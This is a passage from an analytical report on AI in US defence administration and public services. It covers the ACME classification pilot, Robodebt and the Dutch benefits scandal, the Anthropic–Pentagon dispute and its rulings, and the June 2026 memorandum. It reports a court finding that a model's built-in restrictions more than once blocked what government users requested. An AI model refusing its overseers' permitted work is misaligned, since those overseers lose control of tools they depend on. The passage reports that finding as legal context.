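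A third programme involves official secrets. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot, to start within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the system would eventually become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for decisions about what to classify in the first place, which specially designated officials have historically made. The phrase could describe a database of officials' decisions, which needs ordinary record-keeping, or software that makes the decisions itself, which needs a person to approve the more dangerous ones.

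The department has good reasons to want help. An August notice to industry described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. At one minute per page, the backlog would occupy about 1,300 people for a year. But software that got 1% of the pages wrong would mislabel 1.4 million.

Some of those errors would be much worse than others. An official can later release a harmless page that the system kept secret, but can't undo the release of a page that reveals a radar's weakness to an enemy. Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, also told Lawrence that an adversary can piece together a secret from documents that each reveal little. A sensible control would let the software raise a page's classification by itself, but require a person to approve every reduction and to review related documents together.

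### Hiring and benefits

Small errors can also do a lot of damage when one system makes many decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He argues that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

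Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled in Anthropic's case, allowed Mobley's lawsuit to proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so an unfair rule affecting only one in 1,000 would have affected more than a million applications. Lin's May 2025 order shows how large a dispute over office software can become, but it addressed who could join the case, not whether Workday's tools discriminate.

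Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and didn't use AI, clearly caused harm. It took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months without work, the scheme treated them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so they appeared to owe money. The government had removed most of the human checking that used to catch such mistakes. In 2020 it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts worth A$721 million.

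In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a self-learning AI model to give applications a risk score, and one of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, since strict rules could make a family repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. Amnesty International's investigation found that an official reviewed the applications with high scores but got no information about why the model had flagged them, so the human in the loop could not check the system's reasons.

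Both scandals weaken the argument that office errors are correctable. A recipient could in principle dispute a Robodebt letter, but might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before. An error is correctable in practice only if the person affected can get someone to correct it before it does serious damage. Robodebt also shows that a risk assessment should not consider only whether the software is AI, because a spreadsheet can do the same harm.

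### Office tools that affect combat

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the US military has quietly adopted AI for communications, coding, IT support and data processing, and that even these routine uses can introduce security risks. The risk depends on what the tool is allowed to do. An IT assistant that only explains how to reset a password is nearly harmless, but one that can reset the password itself might give an attacker access to an officer's account. That risk is a good reason to limit the tool's permissions, but it doesn't make IT support as dangerous as targeting.

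Errors in supply and personnel tools can affect combat even if no one attacks the tools. A maintenance program may wrongly list a helicopter as fit to fly, or a personnel system may show that a unit has enough trained medics when half of them have left. A commander who plans an attack on that information could lose people even if every weapon works. The Mack Institute acknowledges that enterprise and warfighting functions overlap, and argues that logistics 10% faster than an enemy's attacks could significantly change a war's outcome. Most individual logistics errors are small, however.

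Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, gives a more fundamental reason to separate enterprise uses from combat uses. He argues that AI works well in commerce because businesses produce plenty of data, repeat the same transactions many times and operate under laws that everyone more or less follows. In war, data is unreliable, opportunities for training are rare and the enemy does not follow a shared set of rules. AI's success in business may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform in combat.

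Lindsay also argues that an army that replaces a person with a machine has to change other things too. Cars replaced horses only because people built roads, garages and petrol stations. In the same way, he expects armies that adopt AI to build more bureaucracy around it and to use it more in orderly settings.

He was sceptical about speed and joked that war at machine speed is always ten years away, but the pace of strikes on the first day of the Iran war suggests otherwise. His point about data has held up better, since the strike on the school in Minab apparently resulted from an outdated record, the kind of problem he expected.

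By Lindsay's reasoning, the important difference is between stable and unstable conditions, which is not the same as the difference between enterprise and combat uses. Payroll is much the same in war and peace, but a program that predicts how long a lorry takes to deliver fuel may be excellent only until an attack destroys a bridge on the route.

How controversial a use is can therefore vary independently of its risk. In this table, risk means the harm that one or more errors could do with no person checking.

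| | Little public dispute | Much public dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Drafting sermons or meeting notes | Drafting film scripts |
| **Higher risk** | Declassifying documents, forecasting ammunition in battle | Choosing targets, stopping benefits |

The functions in the lower left need the most attention from an internal reviewer, because journalists and courts are least likely to find their problems first.

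### How the Anthropic dispute began

A well-known dispute over military AI began with an office platform, GenAI.mil. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department approached Anthropic about putting its model Claude on the platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons, but the department wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses.

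Anthropic's chief executive set out its position on 26 February 2026. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, accepted that the department makes military decisions and listed work that Claude already did for it, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He refused only two uses:

- **Mass domestic surveillance.** Amodei considered this incompatible with democratic values.
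- **Fully autonomous weapons.** He thought such weapons might eventually prove critical for defence, but that current models were not reliable enough and that proper guardrails didn't exist.

The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. He said it also did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (Common Dreams). He asked to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and called this a common-sense request (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The department gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. the next day to agree.

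If neither side wanted these uses, the dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance", as Fortune (2026) suggested. The two statements support this. Amodei defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that picks and attacks its targets automatically, with no human in the loop. A loitering munition that picks its own targets in an area a commander has chosen arguably meets his definition, but a Pentagon official could honestly say that it involves a human, because the commander chose the area.

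The two sides disagreed about the law on surveillance. Parnell relied on mass surveillance being illegal, and Amodei replied, in effect, that some of it is legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, so a promise to stay within the law would not stop it from using AI to combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The two forbidden uses also fall on different sides of the supposed division between combat and enterprise uses. An autonomous weapon is for combat, but merging purchased records is data processing and technically resembles software that looks for benefits fraud. Anthropic accepted operational planning and cyber operations, which are much closer to combat than merging records is. Its objections concerned the loss of human judgment over lethal force and the power of a state over its own citizens.

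### What the courts decided

When the deadline passed, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Amodei said it had never done to an American company. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The penalties against Anthropic went well beyond combat uses. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military". Taken literally, this would have barred an aircraft maker from using Claude even for routine office work.

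Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising it, and had no clear basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. MeriTalk notes that her ruling left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

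The federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. It noted that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also found that the department had acted because of an essential contract term, not the company's political views.

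According to the majority opinion, a dispute arose over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, although a disagreement about what a contract means is not necessarily an objection to the operation.

At a July hearing, the government's lawyers said that AI models are so enormous and "opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, ABC News reports. If so, the same is true of the models that replaced Claude. Accepting every lawful use removes one source of conflict with a vendor, but it doesn't make the vendor's model easier to inspect.

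On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the court probably would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the label under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the department's systems.

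Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. According to Vincent, he called relying on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute. Avoiding such reliance is sensible for any organisation, since a vendor can go bankrupt, fall behind or refuse a request.

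### The June memorandum's terms for vendors

The White House memorandum of June 2026, which also ordered the update of the autonomy directive, made the Pentagon's position policy for all national-security agencies. The agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. They must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

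Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency may grant waivers of up to one year for limited exceptions, such as an urgent operational need. The agency's head must report each waiver to the White House within 30 days.

It is unclear how much a vendor may still restrict the government's use of its products. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with companies that wish to limit that use. The memorandum's text doesn't go quite that far. It prohibits the *capability* to prevent use, which plainly covers a remote off switch and probably covers a model trained to refuse certain tasks. A written promise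 not to use the model for domestic surveillance gives the vendor no such capability, but an agency that wanted to punish a vendor for demanding that promise could still call the demand a pattern of conduct.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supports the administration's position, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations" and that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war. Soldiers would be in danger if a vendor switched off their software during a battle.

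But a vendor may be the first to discover a fault. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model by itself even if it had safety concerns. If its engineers found that an update made a model confuse ambulances with troop carriers, they would have to persuade an official to act, perhaps while strikes continued. A better contract would deny the vendor an off switch but require it to report serious faults immediately. It would also give a designated officer the duty and authority to suspend the affected function.

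The same terms can apply to office software, because the memorandum protects any AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. A program that schedules ammunition deliveries could easily qualify.

The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 national-security memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance", which evidently includes the framework that limited casualty estimates. Officials were to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, consistent to the extent appropriate with the rules for other federal systems, such as M-25-21. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy organisation EPIC, says the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties. The memorandum does hold commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting those liberties, but it gives citizens no rights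 they could enforce in court.

### Why EU law regulates CV screening but not military AI

The EU's AI Act will impose strict duties on a company that uses AI to rank job applicants, but it excludes AI used only for military purposes. Differences in risk can't explain the exclusion, because a wrong target list can kill a family, which is worse than someone missing out on a job because of a wrong ranking.

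Jurisdiction explains much of why the EU AI Act covers enterprise uses but not military ones. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act is mainly a law about products sold in a common market, so the EU can regulate hiring software on the same basis as toys and lifts.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only military uses. During the negotiations, member governments pushed to exclude defence and national security more generally, which also took some surveillance out of the Act. They had an obvious interest in keeping EU regulators away from their intelligence services.

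There is also a reasonable argument for regulating military AI separately. The law of war already governs attacks, and a regulator that knows about hiring may know little about radar. The argument is less persuasive because governments have not agreed on separate rules for military AI. It is also weak for a defence ministry's office software, which has more in common with a bank's software than with the software in a missile.

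The United States makes a similar division. M-25-21 covers hiring software on an ordinary Pentagon network but not AI that is part of a national security system. Jurisdiction can't explain that choice, because the federal government has full authority over the armed forces. Secrecy and the military's wish for freedom of action are more likely reasons.

The political power of the people affected probably matters in both enterprise and combat uses. Job applicants can vote, join unions and hire lawyers, while people living near a foreign battlefield can do none of these things in the country whose military is choosing the targets. Lawmakers therefore hear more about unfair hiring than about unreliable target lists, and an official who judges risk by the amount of regulation will underestimate the risk to foreigners. The EU AI Act excludes military uses, but a defence ministry is still free to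 require trained overseers, a working stop button and protection against automation bias for its target-ranking software, as the Act will for a CV-screening tool.
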